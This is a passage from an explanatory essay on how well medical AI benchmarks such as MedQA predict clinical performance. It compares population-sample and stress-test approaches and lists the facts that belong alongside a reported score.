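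Every model did worse on the notes than on the questions. Alaa and colleagues emphasize the fourth column, where the figures would be close to 1 if MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly. They are only a little above each model's average on the notes, so Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict a right decision about a similar patient.

MedQA looks somewhat better in the last column. PMY MedLlama got about 45 percent of the notes right when it had answered the matching question correctly, and about 9 percent when it hadn't. So for most of the models, the questions did identify topics they did better on. But the seven models' ranking on MedQA had a rank correlation of about zero with their ranking on the notes. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the notes.

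Seven models is a very small sample, and all of them are old. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, so its low score may have little to do with what it knew. The matching was also rough, because a question and a note needed to share only a drug or a diagnosis. A question about pneumonia in a student could be paired with a note about somebody like Mrs. Ames. Alaa and colleagues suggest that researchers and clinicians should agree on a better measure of similarity. They also found that the notes mention many more medical concepts than the questions do, which probably explains some of the drop.

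*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which compared at least three models on a clinical task. MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with these results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was the highest correlation among the 15 benchmarks checked, but the benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.73 to 0.79 on average. By a second measure, MedQA would put two models in the same order as a clinical study roughly three times out of four.

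However, "clinical" is a loose label here, because 78 percent of the results came from vignettes, quizzes and board exams, and two-thirds from multiple-choice questions. The correlation was strongest where the clinical task was most like an exam.

| Source of the clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Patients' common questions | 0.58 | 8 |
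| Vignettes | 0.54 | 34 |
| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

The correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis but 0.28 for extracting information from clinical texts. It was 0.87 in orthopedics but only 0.38 in general internal medicine, which would treat many patients like Mrs. Ames. The overall correlation of 0.59 therefore probably overstates how well MedQA predicts performance with actual patients.

MedQA looks less special beside their results for non-medical tests. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, the same as MedMCQA. HumanEval, a test of writing computer programs, reached 0.52. Much of the correlation presumably exists because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Alaa and colleagues explain that a valid test should also correlate little with tests of unrelated skills, and on this evidence the medical exams do poorly by that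 standard.

Kim and Yoon estimated the 42 percent of medical benchmark scores that were unpublished, and the average task compared only 3.6 models, so the correlations for small groups of tasks are rough. Their models range from very weak to the best of 2024, so the correlation is likely to be lower among today's strongest models, which all score near the top of MedQA.

Diagnostic scores predict performance less well when a model has to hold a conversation. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) reports that MedQA scores don't predict scores on AgentClinic-MedQA, a conversational test, and Bean and colleagues found a similar result with people acting out a scenario. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from that experiment to estimate how much of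 the gap a better benchmark could close. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single messages from ordinary people lowered the models' accuracy at naming a relevant condition from 95 to 83 percent, and a full conversation lowered it to 64 percent. Accuracy fell further, to 34 percent, when people had to give the final answer themselves.

A benchmark with messages from real people and full conversations could reproduce the first 31 points of that drop. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, so a test of the model alone would miss them no matter how closely its cases matched the population. How the 31 points divide between messages and conversation depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues made the changes, and all the numbers come from that one experiment.

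### An estimate or a stress test?

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should resemble a population at all. One view treats the score as an estimate of how a model would do on new cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions for such an estimate. The test cases must be independent of the model, so it can't have trained on them, and there must be enough of them, drawn independently from the same population as the new cases. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but a wider conclusion, such as "this model is good at diagnosis", requires stating and defending further assumptions.

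The argument for this view is that people use scores as estimates anyway. When a company announces that its system is right 83 percent of the time, a hospital manager will naturally apply that figure to the hospital's own patients. Medical researchers already expect a new laboratory test's reported accuracy to hold for the patients who will be tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise developing and evaluating a test in the population that will use it.

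The other view is that a benchmark should deliberately include hard cases, such as the meningitis cases that a random sample would probably lack. Raman and colleagues note that critics have questioned whether a benchmark can be truly representative, and whether builders should try to make it so. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) stress a different use, which is to compare systems under the same conditions and give developers a problem to work on. Hard cases suit this use better than a large number of routine ones.

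Stress tests have found weaknesses. Gu (2025) reports that leading models often answered medical questions correctly after researchers removed images the questions depended on, and changed their answers after trivial changes to the wording. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, searched intensive care records for confusing pairs of patients. In one task, two patients have similar findings but only one has a given diagnosis, and a model must say yes to one and no to the other. In another, two patients have the same diagnosis but very different findings.

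Llama 3.3 70B, one of the thirteen models tested, recognized the diagnosis in 36 percent of the patients who had it and correctly rejected it in 80 percent of those who didn't. If its answers to the two similar patients were unrelated, it would get both right about 29 percent of the time (0.36 × 0.80). It got both right only 20 percent of the time, so it must often have given both patients the same answer.

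That finding is useful for understanding what confuses the model, but 36 and 80 percent shouldn't be put into the formula for an intensive care unit, because Yu and colleagues deliberately kept the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, and ordinary patients are less confusing. They also warn of missed diagnoses in "realistic medical settings". They may well be right, but their test can't show how often diagnoses would be missed.

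| Claim | Sample of a population | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is right about 88 percent of this clinic's patients" | Supported, within the margin of error | Not supported |
| "Y is better than X on complex cases" | Supported only with enough complex cases | Supported for the kind of cases tested |
| "The model can miss pneumonia when there is no fever" | Supported if such patients happen to be included | Supported by a handful of clear misses |
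| "The model never misses meningitis" | Not supported | Not supported |

No benchmark can support the last claim, because a test can only put an upper limit on the error rate. A model that misses none of 100 test cases could still miss up to 3 percent of similar cases.

A builder can serve both purposes by oversampling complex or dangerous cases and publishing how common each stratum is among real patients. Readers can then reweight the results for an overall estimate and still see the accuracy on meningitis, which would hardly change the average. This works only if the cases within each stratum are a fair sample, which they are not when builders choose cases by what models get wrong, as in the MedXpertQA filters. Li found that such filters also make it unfair to compare models used in the filtering with other models. If builders keep the questions that few of a panel of models can solve,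 a panel member's own vote can lower its score but never raise it.

MedQA and CUPCase use the questions and reports that were available. They neither sample a population nor select cases to probe a particular weakness, so they don't really fit either view. Scores on such sets support comparisons of models on the same items, but most larger claims need other evidence.

### What to state alongside a score

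Usher-Smith and colleagues write that, under the STARD guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should describe their participants in detail, including disease severity. Alaa and colleagues point out that MedQA doesn't specify any disease, population or demographic group. Raman and colleagues propose a BenchmarkCard, a short form on which benchmark builders record who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether the model can ask questions, and who makes the final decision. They haven't yet tested whether such cards change how people use scores.

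A reader could do the calculations above if a diagnostic score were reported with a few more facts. The right-hand column gives these facts for Model X on an invented benchmark of 200 cases.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults who come to one city's emergency departments, including those sent home |
| Results by stratum | Simple cases 0.92, complex cases 0.55 |
| Number of cases | 180 simple and 20 complex, so the second figure could be off by 0.22 |
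| Groups left out | Children, and anyone who arrived by ambulance |
| Source of the cases | Consecutive patients at one hospital, with diagnoses checked after 30 days |
| Dates | Patients from March 2026, model version from June 2026 |

The dates let a reader judge the risk of contamination. They also matter because a later version of the same model may behave differently. The example also shows which cases to collect next. Another 180 patients like Mrs. Ames would cut the margin of error on the weakest figure from 22 points to about 7, while another 180 simple cases would barely improve the estimate for a clinic where most patients are complex.
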